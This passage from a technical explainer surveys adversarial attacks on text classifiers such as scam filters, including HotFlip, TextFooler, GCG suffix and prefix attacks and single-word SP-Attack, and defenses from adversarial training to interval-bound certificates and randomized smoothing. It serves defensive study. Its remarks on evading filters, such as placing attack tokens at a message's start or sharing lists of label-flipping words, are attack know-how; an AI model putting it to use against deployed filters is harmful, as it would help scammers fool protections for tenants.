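A third kind of search stays among vectors but uses the list of substitutes to decide where to look. For a word whose original vector and substitutes' vectors are $v_1, \dots, v_m$, it considers every weighted average

$$v = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j v_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j = 1$$

If "deposit" can become "retainer" or "payment", the region is a triangle with the three words at its corners. This kind of region, called a convex hull, contains every allowed substitute, however far it is from the original word, and leaves out directions that don't lead to a substitute.

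ASCC (adversarial sparse convex combination) searches this convex hull with gradients, starting from some set of weights and changing them step by step to raise the loss. A penalty pushes most of the weight onto a few words, because a real attacker has to choose a single word. Yoo and Qi describe the method as training the model to withstand the worst vector in the hull. Each step takes about one forward and one backward pass, as in FreeLB, regardless of the number of substitutes.

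DNE (Dirichlet neighborhood ensemble) draws the weights for its mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. Each mixture adds about as much computation as one more training text. DNE also classifies several mixtures of each message at test time and combines the results, so the finished filter is slower too.

Some of the training in both methods goes to mixtures of word vectors that nobody can type. Both are also hard to combine with tokenizers that split words into pieces, because "retainer" may become more pieces than "deposit" and the vectors then don't line up. A gradient search inside the hull can still miss the worst corner.

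### Why random changes cover so little

A developer could skip the search for adversarial examples and add randomly altered copies of each text instead. In Ivgi and Berant's experiments, four to eight random copies per text worked at least as well as offline adversarial augmentation, and training was about ten times faster. Random copies help because, over a whole training set, the model encounters most of the common substitutions many times and learns, for example, that "film" and "movie" are interchangeable.

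Random copies rarely contain the change that breaks a given message. If one in a thousand versions of a message is harmful, eight random copies include a harmful one less than 1% of the time. A median IMDB review has 10<sup>31</sup> versions, so eight copies cover a tiny fraction of them. A search guided by the loss also looks at few versions, but it moves toward the harmful ones.

### Trying every allowed change

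To test how much adversarial training achieves, Huang and colleagues tried every allowed change to a text. They used small convolutional networks, which classify a text by detecting short patterns of letters or words. For each task they trained one network normally, one with random changes and one on adversarial examples from HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to estimate which substitutions will raise the loss most. During training they allowed up to three changes per text and gave the original and altered versions equal weight.

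They then measured each network's accuracy on the clean test set, its accuracy after a HotFlip attack, and the share of test texts it classified correctly under every allowed change. The last figure is a true certified accuracy because it accounts for every allowed change. For the news dataset AG News, they stopped at two typos because three produced too many versions. All percentages in the table are shares of the whole test set.

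| Texts and allowed changes | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Correct under every change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST film reviews, three typos | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| | Random changes | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| SST film reviews, three synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| | Random changes | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
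| | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| AG News, two typos | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| | Random changes | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |

After adversarial training on SST, accuracy under HotFlip's typo attack was only four points below clean accuracy, but about two thirds of the sentences that survived the attack could still be misclassified with a set of typos that HotFlip missed. A network trained with interval bounds, which cover all the allowed changes at once, classified 73.1% of the sentences correctly under every one of them.

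HotFlip missed some tiny changes. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 2,951 versions with one to three typos. HotFlip found none that changed the label from negative to positive, even though changing "seen" to "sern" was enough.

The difference between the last two columns is much larger for typos on SST than for synonyms, and Huang and colleagues link this to the size of the perturbation set. An SST sentence has at most 5,136 versions with synonyms but up to 1.4 million with typos. A search that checks a limited number of versions covers a smaller share of a larger set, and a larger set is also more likely to contain a version that fools the model. Suppose each version had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of fooling the model. A text with 5,136 versions would have about a 40% chance of containing one that does, and a text with 1.4 million would almost certainly contain one.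 Real versions are not independent, because many of them share the same typo, but having more versions still makes a harmful one more likely.

The number of possible versions cannot fully explain the difference, though. An AG News item has up to 260,282 versions with two typos, about fifty times as many as an SST sentence has with three synonyms, yet the difference was only 3.9 points. Many words in a news item usually indicate its topic, so two typos rarely hide it, whereas the verdict in a one-sentence review is easier to hide.

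Adversarial training also teaches the network mainly to handle the kinds of changes that the attack finds. On SST typos, it raised accuracy under HotFlip by 38 points but raised the share of sentences that withstood every change by only 16 points.

### When the attacker uses a different method

A real attacker will probably not search for adversarial examples in the same way as the developer. In Yoo and Qi's tests, training BERT with A2T cut the A2T attack's success rate on IMDB from 42.9% to 12.7%. Other attacks' success rates fell less; TextFooler's, for example, dropped from 85.0% to 66.0%. On the short reviews in the MR collection, TextFooler's success rate fell only from 91.6% to 90.6%, and on Yelp reviews it rose slightly.

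A defense looks much better when it is tested on adversarial examples made to fool a different model. Yoo and Qi collected IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the ordinary BERT, and the A2T-trained model classified 94% of them correctly. But when TextFooler attacked the A2T-trained model directly, it succeeded 66% of the time.

Where an attack edits a text can matter as much as how it searches for the edit. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained spam filters and other classifiers to resist GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose ten tokens and adds them to the end of a text. The filters also became more robust against a weaker attack that adds tokens in the same place. When GCG instead inserted the tokens 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When it put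 them at the start, no model reliably stayed robust. A filter trained only on attacks at the end of messages may therefore be easy to fool with tokens added at the start.

### Single words that fool many messages

An attacker doesn't always need a new search for each message. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, found that adding the word "online" repeatedly made a classifier label business news as technology news. To find such words, they defined the flip capability $\kappa(w)$ of a word *w* as the share of correctly classified texts whose label changes when *w* replaces some word in the text. A classifier's robustness to single-word changes is then

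$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w)$$

where *V* is the vocabulary. Computing this exactly for BERT on AG News took 197 hours on one graphics processor. The most effective 0.1% of the words, about 30 out of 30,000, could each flip at least 38.7% of the news items. On MR the figure was 49.4%. These numbers overstate the weakness somewhat, because $\kappa$ ignores meaning. Replacing "superb" with "awful" counts as a flip even though the label ought to change.

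SP-Attack takes the 50 words with the highest estimated flip capability, tries them at different positions in a text, and picks the label-changing edit that best preserves meaning and fluency. Against an undefended BERT, it succeeded on 82.7% of the correctly classified AG News items and 93.5% of the MR reviews. Human raters thought the original label still fit 87% of the altered news items and 93% of the altered reviews.

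Finding the 50 words requires gradients from the model, but someone with access could share the list with people who don't have access. Attackers can also collect such words from experience. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) built a dictionary of harmful substitutions from earlier data. Using this dictionary, their attack on sentiment classifiers succeeded 99.7% of the time and needed about 27 queries per text.

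The matching defense, SP-Defense, continues training the classifier on texts with one changed word. It uses gradients to choose the replacement in half of each batch. The other half mixes unaltered texts with texts where the replacement is either random or a word much more common under a different label. This cut SP-Attack's success rate against BERT on AG News from 82.7% to 33.7%, while accuracy on unaltered texts rose slightly, from 93.7% to 94.3%. On the other three datasets, which covered film reviews and hate speech, success rates fell from 82–94% to 62–69%. The defense did not help DistilBERT, a smaller model, on MR.

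In MIT's own report on the work, *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, Chandler (2025) writes that the attack success rate fell from 66% to 33.7% in some tests. The 66% appears to be the rate for a BERT model already trained on random word changes, so the comparison is between two defenses. With the better defense, changing a single word still fooled the news classifier on about a third of the items it had originally classified correctly.

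### Model size and computing power

Current classifiers often build on much larger models than BERT, but size alone does not reliably make them more robust. Howe and colleagues tested models from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters and found that, without adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes harder to fool. Their spam filters became easier to fool as model size increased from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which tested attacks meant to make chat models answer harmful requests, likewise found that the benefit of size varied with the type of attack.

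Adversarial training helped far more reliably. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the original data. Five rounds cut the attack's success rate on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but each round took so much more computation that they needed more in total.

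The attacker can respond by searching longer. For a given model, Howe and colleagues estimated how much computing power an attack needs to succeed 2% of the time. On the spam task this grows roughly as a power of the computing power that the defender spends on training:

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defense}}^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If *s* were 0.5, for instance, doubling the training would raise the effort an attack requires by only 41%. An attacker who also doubled their effort would gain an advantage, and this was true for every model size tested. Larger models started from a better position, and if that trend continues, attacking very large models could eventually take more effort than defending them, though this extrapolates from one family of attacks.

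The comparison is less bleak for a message filter because the defender trains the model once, while the attacker has to run the attack for every text they alter. GCG also needs the model's gradients, which the rental website doesn't publish. But a scammer who finds one wording that works can send it to thousands of people.

### Training the message filter

The rental website could sensibly start by adding a few copies of each message with words randomly replaced, using the substitutes in its specification. This takes little computation and provides a baseline for judging methods that need more. The next step is to search the same substitutes for adversarial examples during training, repeating the search as the model changes. Shifting the vectors is worth trying if the main goal is better clean accuracy, but the evidence that it stops word substitutions is poor. Since scammers can also add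 whole sentences, some of the training examples should contain added text at the beginning, middle and end.

The lists of substitutes need more care in training than in testing. Ivgi and Berant found that TextFooler had replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a positive review. Such an edit only makes a test score misleading, but if it enters the training data with its old label, it teaches the model to treat "unconvincing" as praise. Yoo and Qi suspect that this happens more often when the substitutes come from a language model, which selects words that fit the sentence whether or not they mean the same as the originals. In their tests, training on examples with these substitutes usually reduced clean accuracy, while ordinary A2T usually raised it a little.

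The site should alter honest messages as well as scams. If only the scams contain odd synonyms and misspellings, the model may learn to treat odd wording as a sign of fraud and start flagging tenants who write in a second language.

Adversarial fine-tuning can erase some of what a pre-trained model already knew, so the model that is more robust after ordinary fine-tuning may not stay ahead. In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) used the genetic attack on IMDB to test BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pre-training. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy under attack was 42.1% for RoBERTa and 38.1% for BERT. After adversarial fine-tuning, it was 70.3% for RoBERTa and 74.8% for BERT. The researchers attribute the lost knowledge to long training on texts unlike those the models learned from. Adding a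 training term that rewards the model for keeping its original features raised accuracy to 73.5% for RoBERTa and 77.2% for BERT.

Adversarial training may also make the highlights slightly more faithful to the model. When Yoo and Qi deleted the words that LIME ranked highest, BERT's confidence fell somewhat more if the model had been trained with A2T. Protecting the highlights from an attacker is a separate task, which developers can do with adversarial training that targets the attributions themselves.

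Several results should make the site suspicious that its filter only looks robust:

- **Only the training attack fails.** The site should also run attacks with a different search, different substitutes and edits in other positions, and each must search against the finished model.
- **A larger budget makes no difference.** In Huang and colleagues' synonym tests, accuracy under HotFlip leveled off as the number of allowed changes grew, but trying every change still turned up new failures. A flat curve can mean that the search has run out of ideas.
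- **Altered texts score higher than unaltered ones.** Dong and colleagues warn that an attack which uses the correct label can leave traces of that label in the text. The model can then learn to read the traces.
- **The figures come from training texts.** After SP-Defense, BERT withstood 99.8% of single-word changes to a sample of MR training reviews but only 83.1% on the test reviews.

The site can also repeat Huang and colleagues' exhaustive check on a small scale. A 50-word message with eight substitutes for every word has 78,801 versions with up to two substitutions, which a small classifier can process in minutes. If the check finds many harmful versions that the attacks missed, the measured accuracy under attack is too high, and the error will be larger when more substitutions are allowed and a full check is no longer feasible.

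## Proving robustness with interval bounds

Trying every allowed version of a text works only for small perturbation sets. Interval bound propagation (IBP) can cover a set of any size in roughly the time it takes to classify two texts. It works through the network layer by layer, computing lower and upper bounds on each unit's value over the whole set, up to the score for each label. If the correct label's lower bound is above every other label's upper bound, no allowed version can change the prediction, so the text has a certificate.

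The computed ranges always contain the true ones but are often wider. A certificate from IBP is therefore valid, but a text without one may still be robust. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers, and Jia et al. and Huang et al. adapted it to text in 2019.

### From a list of substitutes to a box

For each number in a word's vector, IBP takes the smallest and largest value among the word and its substitutes. If $\phi(w)_j$ is the *j*-th number in the vector of word *w*, and $S_i(x)$ is the list of words allowed at position *i*, the interval runs from

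$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S_i(x)} \phi(w)_j \quad \text{to} \quad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S_i(x)} \phi(w)_j$$

The intervals for one position form a box that contains the vectors of all the allowed words. Suppose the rental website's filter used vectors with only two numbers, (0.8, 0.5) for "deposit" and (0.6, 0.2) for "retainer". The box for a position that allows both words runs from 0.6 to 0.8 in the first number and from 0.2 to 0.5 in the second.

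Building the boxes takes little computation because the number of word vectors to look up grows with the sum of the list lengths, not their product. A text in which 33 words have eight substitutes each has about 10<sup>31</sup> versions, but its boxes require only 297 word vectors.

### Rules for each kind of layer

A linear layer multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. To get the highest possible output, IBP takes the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative weight. For weights *a* and a constant *b*, the output lies between $\mu - r$ and $\mu + r$, where

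$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\, a^\top (\ell + u) + b, \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{2}\, |a|^\top (u - \ell)$$

Here $\mu$ is the output at the center of the box, and $r$ is the furthest that the output can move from there.

After a linear layer, most networks apply a function that never decreases as its input grows, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval, so ReLU turns the interval from −0.1 to 0.4 into one from 0 to 0.4. These two rules are enough for the convolutional part of a text classifier.

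Other designs also multiply two values that can both change. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a text word by word and keeps a running memory, uses such products to control what stays in that memory. Transformers such as BERT use them in attention layers, which determine how much each word influences the others. The smallest and largest products always occur at the ends of the two intervals, so IBP multiplies each end of one interval by each end of the other and keeps the smallest and largest of the four results. For intervals from −1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the resulting interval runs from −4 to 8.

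Attention layers also use softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A word's weight is highest when its own score is as high as possible and all the other scores are as low as possible:

$$u_c^{\text{weight}} = \frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c} + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{\ell_j}}$$

Swapping the upper and lower ends gives the lowest weight. If one word's score lies between 1 and 2 and another's between 0 and 1, the first word's weight lies between 0.50 and 0.88 and the second's between 0.12 and 0.50. The two upper ends add up to 1.38, although the actual weights always add up to 1. Each interval is exact by itself, but together they pass the next layer combinations of weights that cannot occur.

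### A robust text without a certificate

The same problem can arise with a single word. Suppose the filter scores a message by subtracting the second number of the word's vector from the first, then adding −0.2 for the rest of the message. A score above zero means "scam". The message scores 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.1 with "deposit" and 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2 with "retainer". The filter flags both versions, and the true worst score is 0.1.

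The center of the box is (0.7, 0.35), which gives $\mu$ = 0.15. The half-widths are 0.1 and 0.15, so $r$ = 0.25, and the score runs from −0.1 to 0.4. Because the lower end is negative, the text gets no certificate. The score of −0.1 occurs at the corner (0.6, 0.5), which combines the first number of "retainer" with the second number of "deposit" and is not the vector of any word.

Jia and colleagues deal with this by passing each word's vector through a small learned layer before drawing the box:

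$$\phi(w) = \text{ReLU}\big(g(\phi^{\text{pre}}(w))\big)$$

Here $\phi^{\text{pre}}(w)$ is the word's pretrained vector and *g* is a linear layer that the model learns. In the example, the model could learn a *g* that subtracts the second number from the first. "Deposit" then becomes 0.3 and "retainer" 0.4. The interval around these two values gives a score between 0.1 and 0.2, so the text gets its certificate.

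The order of the two steps matters. If IBP draws the box around the original vectors and then applies the same layer, the difference runs from 0.1 to 0.6 and the lowest score is again −0.1. In Jia and colleagues' tests on IMDB development reviews, a convolutional network (CNN) reached 72.5% certified accuracy with the layer before the box, but at most 52.2% with the layer after the box or left out. The layer can only fix impossible combinations within one word, because it has to work on each word separately.

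### Training for narrow ranges

An ordinary network's ranges are usually far too wide to prove anything, so the developer has to train the network to have narrow ones. Jia and colleagues minimize a mixture of two losses:

$$(1-\kappa)\, L(x, y) + \kappa\, L_{\text{worst}}(x, y)$$

$L$ is the ordinary loss on the unaltered text. $L_{\text{worst}}$ is the loss the model would have if the correct label got its lowest possible score and every other label its highest. In the example without the learned layer, a score of 0.1 gives an ordinary loss of 0.644, and the lowest score of −0.1 gives a worst-case loss of 0.744. With $\kappa$ = 0.8, the value Jia and colleagues used on IMDB, the mixture is 0.724.

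Adversarial training can underestimate the worst-case loss, because its search may miss the worst allowed version of the text. $L_{\text{worst}}$ may overestimate that loss but never underestimates it, so if training makes $L_{\text{worst}}$ small, the loss on every allowed version is small too.

Training works better if the boxes start small. Jia and colleagues shrink each box toward the original word's vector and let it grow to full size over the first part of training. Starting with full-size boxes lowered the CNN's certified accuracy on development reviews from 72.5% to 67.6%. The researchers also raised $\kappa$ gradually, but keeping it at its final value throughout gave slightly higher certified accuracy, 74.5%. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

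Huang and colleagues use nearly the same loss, but their $\kappa$ is the weight of the ordinary loss and falls from 1 to 0.25. A developer who copies a setting from one project to the other has to swap the two weights.

### A tighter shape for a small budget

The boxes let every word change at once, which is appropriate if the attacker can change any number of words. If the attacker may change only three words or characters, the boxes cover far more than the perturbation set, so many robust texts don't get a certificate.

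Huang and colleagues therefore use a different shape, a simplex, for a budget of $\delta$ changes. They list every version of the text with exactly one change. They then take each version's vectors and exaggerate the difference from the original by a factor of $\delta$:

$$z^{(m)} = x_0 + \delta\,(p^{(m)} - x_0)$$

where $x_0$ stands for the original text's vectors and $p^{(m)}$ for those of the *m*-th version. The simplex is the region between these exaggerated points and the original. It contains every text with up to $\delta$ changes, because a text with three changes is the average of three points that each exaggerate one of those changes threefold.

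IBP gets the ranges for the first layer by passing each point through the layer and recording the lowest and highest output of each unit. From the second layer on, it uses the ordinary rules.

For example, suppose a unit in the first layer has the value 1.0 for the original text. Five words have one substitute each, and the substitutes lower the value by 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Budget | True lowest value | Lowest value from the boxes | Lowest value from the simplex |
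|---|---|---|---|
| 2 changes | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 changes | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

With two changes, the simplex gives a much tighter bound than the boxes. With five, its bound is looser, because it counts the most harmful substitution five times. Both bounds are valid, so a builder can compute both for each unit and keep the tighter one.

Huang and colleagues also used the simplex to train the SST network that withstood typos far better than the adversarially trained one.

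### Results on film reviews

Jia and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 IMDB reviews in which the attacker could replace any number of words. They ran the genetic attack on each model and computed certificates for the same reviews. Both columns give shares of all 1,000 reviews.

| Model | Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
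| CNN | Four random copies per review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| CNN | Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Averaged word vectors | Interval bounds | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| LSTM | Interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The share of reviews that a model gets right under every allowed change lies between the values in the two columns. For the CNN trained with interval bounds, these values differ by only 0.8 points, or eight reviews. For the CNN trained on random copies, the share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

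Making the CNN provably robust lowered its clean accuracy from 89% to 81%, probably because narrow ranges rule out some of the patterns that an ordinary network uses. The network did not simply memorize its training data, since it classified only 86% of the training reviews correctly. Making it deeper or wider did not help.

IBP training can reduce clean accuracy much more on other tasks. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, trained IBP models to sort questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics. Clean accuracy fell from 72.6% to 63.1% for a CNN and from 74.7% to 54.3% for an LSTM.

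Their own defense pulls the vectors of synonyms together during training and offers no certificate. On IMDB, it gave a CNN 88.1% clean accuracy and at least 81.1% accuracy under each of four attacks. IBP gave 81.7% and at least 75.9%. A builder who only needs good test results might reasonably prefer their defense. But a better search could lower the 81.1%, whereas no search within the perturbation set can reduce an IBP model's accuracy below its certified accuracy.

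Certificates are also quick to compute. Jia and colleagues computed them for 1,000 reviews in five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours. When the attack did fool the IBP-trained CNN, the model's confidence in the correct label had usually been low before the attack. It had given that label a probability above 70% in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the ordinary CNN.

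### Why the ranges widen with depth

IBP records a range for each unit but not how the units vary together. Every layer that combines units can therefore add combinations of values that cannot occur, and the next layer's bounds must cover them too.

A small example shows how fast this can grow. Take a layer that turns two numbers *a* and *b* into

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

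Applying this layer twice returns the original *a* and *b*, so the true ranges after two layers are the same as at the start. But if both numbers start with intervals of equal width, IBP widens the intervals by a factor of 1.41 at each layer. After two layers they are twice as wide as they should be, and after twelve layers, the depth of the standard BERT model, they are 64 times as wide. A real BERT layer contains several steps that can each widen the intervals.

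An LSTM is deep in a similar way, because a change to the first word of a 200-word review passes through 200 updates of the memory. Jia and colleagues suggest that this is why their LSTM did worse than the CNN. The LSTM's two figures in the table differ by only 1.7 points, so training did make the ranges narrow, but the resulting model was less accurate.

Interval bounds can sometimes prove robustness even over long chains of steps. Jia and colleagues also trained an LSTM to tell whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace all the words in between with any others. The method certified the LSTM as robust on all 1,000 test sequences, although these had at most ten words and the task only requires remembering the first word.

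### Certificates for transformers

Plain interval bounds fail on a full-size BERT. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) tried them in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* and report no certified accuracy at all, because the ranges became too wide to use. Yang and colleagues left IBP out of their BERT comparison for the same reason.

Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by using interval bounds only where the network is shallow. Their system passes the text through a small convolutional encoder, and IBP computes an upper bound on how far any allowed substitution can move the encoder's output. The system then adds random noise to the output many times, has BERT classify each noisy copy, and returns the majority label. A statistical argument guarantees that this label stays the same if the encoder's output moves less than a certain distance. If the IBP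 bound is below that distance, the system certifies the text at 99.9% confidence.

This system certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews, compared with 68.60% and 83.81% for a CNN with interval bounds alone. The CNN's 68.60% on IMDB is below the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues reported, probably in part because Zhao and colleagues let the attacker use every listed neighbor, including those a language model would score as a poor fit.

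The other approach replaces the intervals with more precise bounds. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), which presents the first such method for transformers, bounds each unit above and below with linear formulas in its inputs. The formulas represent how units vary together, so opposite effects can cancel. In the example with "deposit" and "retainer", though, the box itself causes the failure, and linear formulas over the same box would still give −0.1.

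Products are the hard part of attention. If *q* lies between $q^L$ and $q^U$ and *k* lies between $k^L$ and $k^U$, then $(q - q^L)(k^U - k)$ cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives an upper limit for the product:

$$qk \le k^U q + q^L k - q^L k^U$$

The same step with $(q^U - q)(k - k^L)$ gives another:

$$qk \le k^L q + q^U k - q^U k^L$$

If both values lie between 0 and 1, these limits are *q* and *k*. When *q* is 1 and *k* is 0, the product is 0, so the limit *k* is exact and the limit *q* is too high by 1. Swapping the values makes *q* the exact limit and *k* the loose one. The 2020 method always uses the first limit. Taking the smaller of the two at each point would be tighter, but the resulting formula would not be linear, and the number of cases would grow exponentially through the layers.

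Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to combine them. The smaller of two numbers *a* and *b* equals $a - \text{ReLU}(a - b)$, and researchers have long known how to put good linear limits on ReLU. One version of their method picks a limit by a simple rule, while the other searches for the combination that best proves the text robust, stopping once it succeeds. They ran 1,400 verification tasks on ten models, including TinyBERT, a reduced version of BERT, and got tighter results than the 2020 method on most of them.

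These proofs are still far from what a message filter needs. Liu, Zhang and Zhao measured how far the vectors of chosen words in a sentence could move before the proof failed. The proof covers a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies within that distance, and they did not count how many texts withstand substitutions from a list. They say the verification of transformers is at a very early stage, and the models they tested are tiny compared with the language models that many companies now use as classifiers.

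### Limiting how fast the output can change

Another way to get a certificate is to limit how steeply the scores can rise or fall. If a network's scores never change by more than *L* times the distance that the input moves, *L* is a Lipschitz constant of the network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this leads to a certificate. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the label cannot change as long as the input moves less than

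$$\frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\, L}$$

where $F_y(x)$ is the winning score. A lead of 1.0 and an *L* of 2 give a safe distance of about 0.35.

The simplest way to find *L* is to multiply the constants of all the layers. In the example of the layer that undoes itself, each constant is 1, so the product for twelve layers is also 1, whereas the intervals became 64 times too wide. But Brau and colleagues warn that for most trained networks the product is far too large, which makes the safe distance correspondingly small. Standard attention layers have no such constant unless the designer changes them or restricts their inputs.

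Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, use a separate limit for each pair of input and output numbers. Their growth bound matrix (GBM) contains a number $M_{ij}$ that is at least as large as the slope of output *i* with respect to input *j* anywhere in the allowed region. If a substitution moves input *j* by $\delta_j$, the output changes by at most

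$$|F_i(x') - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\, |\delta_j|$$

Adding the sum of all the entries to the training loss pushes the network toward gentler slopes. For an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, one pass through the IMDB training data takes 25 seconds with this method, compared with almost five minutes with IBP.

In the "deposit" example, the bound proves less than the box does. Both slopes have size 1, and "retainer" moves the two numbers by 0.2 and 0.3, so the bound allows the score to fall from 0.1 to −0.4, while the box allowed a fall only to −0.1. The matrix also covers only part of the network, either a single step of the LSTM or the convolution and pooling of the CNN. Certifying the label would also require limits for the remaining steps and a check that the total change is smaller than the winning label's lead.

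*S-GBT* (2026) adds limits on how fast the slopes themselves change. If $T_{ijk}$ is the largest possible size of the second derivative with respect to inputs *j* and *k*, its bound is

$$|F_i(x') - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\, |\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\, |\delta_j|\, |\delta_k|$$

The new term is never negative, so for the same network this bound is never tighter than GBM's. Any advantage over GBM must therefore come from training a smoother network. The proof starts from the actual slopes at the original text but then replaces them with the largest slopes in the region, which may be much larger. Second derivatives could tighten the bound if the first sum kept the actual slopes.

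### Recounting the "certified" 90.7%

*S-GBT* claims a certified robust accuracy of 90.7% for a CNN on Yahoo! Answers, 23.4 points above GBM. This figure comes from a table of accuracy under attack, where it is the result for PSO, an attack that evolves a group of altered texts toward ones that fool the model. Nobody computed a certificate for any of these texts, so the figure is not a certified accuracy in the usual sense.

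It also leaves out the texts that the model got wrong to begin with. *S-GBT* measures accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts that the model had already classified correctly, and the CNN's clean accuracy is only 63.3%. The share of all texts that survive the attack is therefore about

$$0.633 \times 0.907 = 0.574$$

or 57%. A reader could have spotted the problem without the definition, since a model that gets 63.3% of unaltered texts right can hardly get 90.7% of all texts right under attack.

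The figures for the older defenses use a different denominator. The rows for IBP and three other defenses are identical to those of Yang and colleagues, who attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts whether or not the model had classified them correctly. The IBP results support this reading. Yang and colleagues report 76.0% for an IBP-trained CNN on IMDB under the genetic attack, close to the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues measured on all texts. If the 76.0% covered only correctly classified texts, the model would have withstood the attack on about 62% of all texts, far below the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues proved for a very similar model.

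Bouri and Saoud also attacked 1,000 randomly chosen texts, and they do not mention limiting these to texts the classifier had labeled correctly. The table compares all three methods on the same basis for the PSO attack. The first two columns of percentages come from *S-GBT*, and the third is their product.

| Dataset and model | S-GBT, clean accuracy | S-GBT, share of correct texts that survive | S-GBT, share of all texts | GBM, share of all texts | IBP, share of all texts |
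|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% | 84.3% | 75.9% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
| Yahoo, CNN | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% | 67.3% | 54.8% |
| Yahoo, LSTM | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% | 68.6% | 47.0% |

By this measure, S-GBT is behind GBM in every row, and also under the two other attacks in the comparison. The reported gain of 23.4 points becomes a loss of about 10. This conclusion depends on how Bouri and Saoud chose which texts to attack. If they too had attacked only correctly classified texts, GBM's 67.3% would fall to 49.0% and S-GBT would be ahead.

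GBM's own headline accuracy has a similar flaw. Bouri and Saoud describe 84.3% on IMDB as certified, but it is also the accuracy under the PSO attack, and the genetic attack brought the same CNN down to 76.6%. Certified accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy under any attack that stays within the perturbation set, so 84.3% cannot be guaranteed against the substitutions the genetic attack used.

### Interval bounds in the message filter

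The rental website needs certificates mainly for scams, which makes interval bounds easier to use. It could apply the worst-case loss only to scam messages and the ordinary loss to honest ones. The network would then have to keep the lowest possible "scam" score high for scams, but wouldn't have to narrow the ranges for honest messages. This may reduce clean accuracy less than Jia and colleagues' training does, though the site would have to test that.

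The site can also run a small network with certificates alongside a more accurate large language model, and flag a message if either model classifies it as a scam. If the small network has a certificate for a scam, the message stays flagged under every allowed substitution, whatever the large model outputs. The drawback is that the site gets the false alarms of both models. It can reduce them by raising the score at which the small network flags a message, but a certificate then requires the lowest possible score to be above that higher threshold.

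Before trusting the certificates, the site should attack the certified messages using the same lists of substitutes. A single success would mean a bug in the software, such as a mismatch between how the tokenizer splits a word and what the box covers. Even without bugs, the certificates will not cover inserted words, because each box belongs to a fixed position and one extra word moves every later word out of its box.

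## Certifying predictions by voting over randomly altered copies

Interval bounds become too wide to be useful in a full-size BERT. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the model's outputs. It makes many randomly altered copies of a message, has a model classify each one, and returns the label with the most votes. An attacker's edit affects only some of the possible copies, so there is a limit to how far it can shift the votes. If the winning label's lead exceeds that limit, the message gets a certificate.

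The model that labels the copies is the base classifier. With *f* as the base classifier and *Z* as a random copy of the text *x*, the smoothed classifier returns

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c} P(f(Z) = c)$$

Any model can serve as the base classifier, because the method uses only its labels. But the model has to classify altered text accurately, so developers usually train it on text altered in the same way. The kind of alteration determines which edits the certificate covers.

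### Copies with random synonyms

SAFER, a method by Ye and colleagues, replaces words with random synonyms. Each word has a list of substitutes that the attacker may use and a pool of similar words. To make a copy, the system replaces every word in the message with a random member of that word's pool, which may be the word itself.

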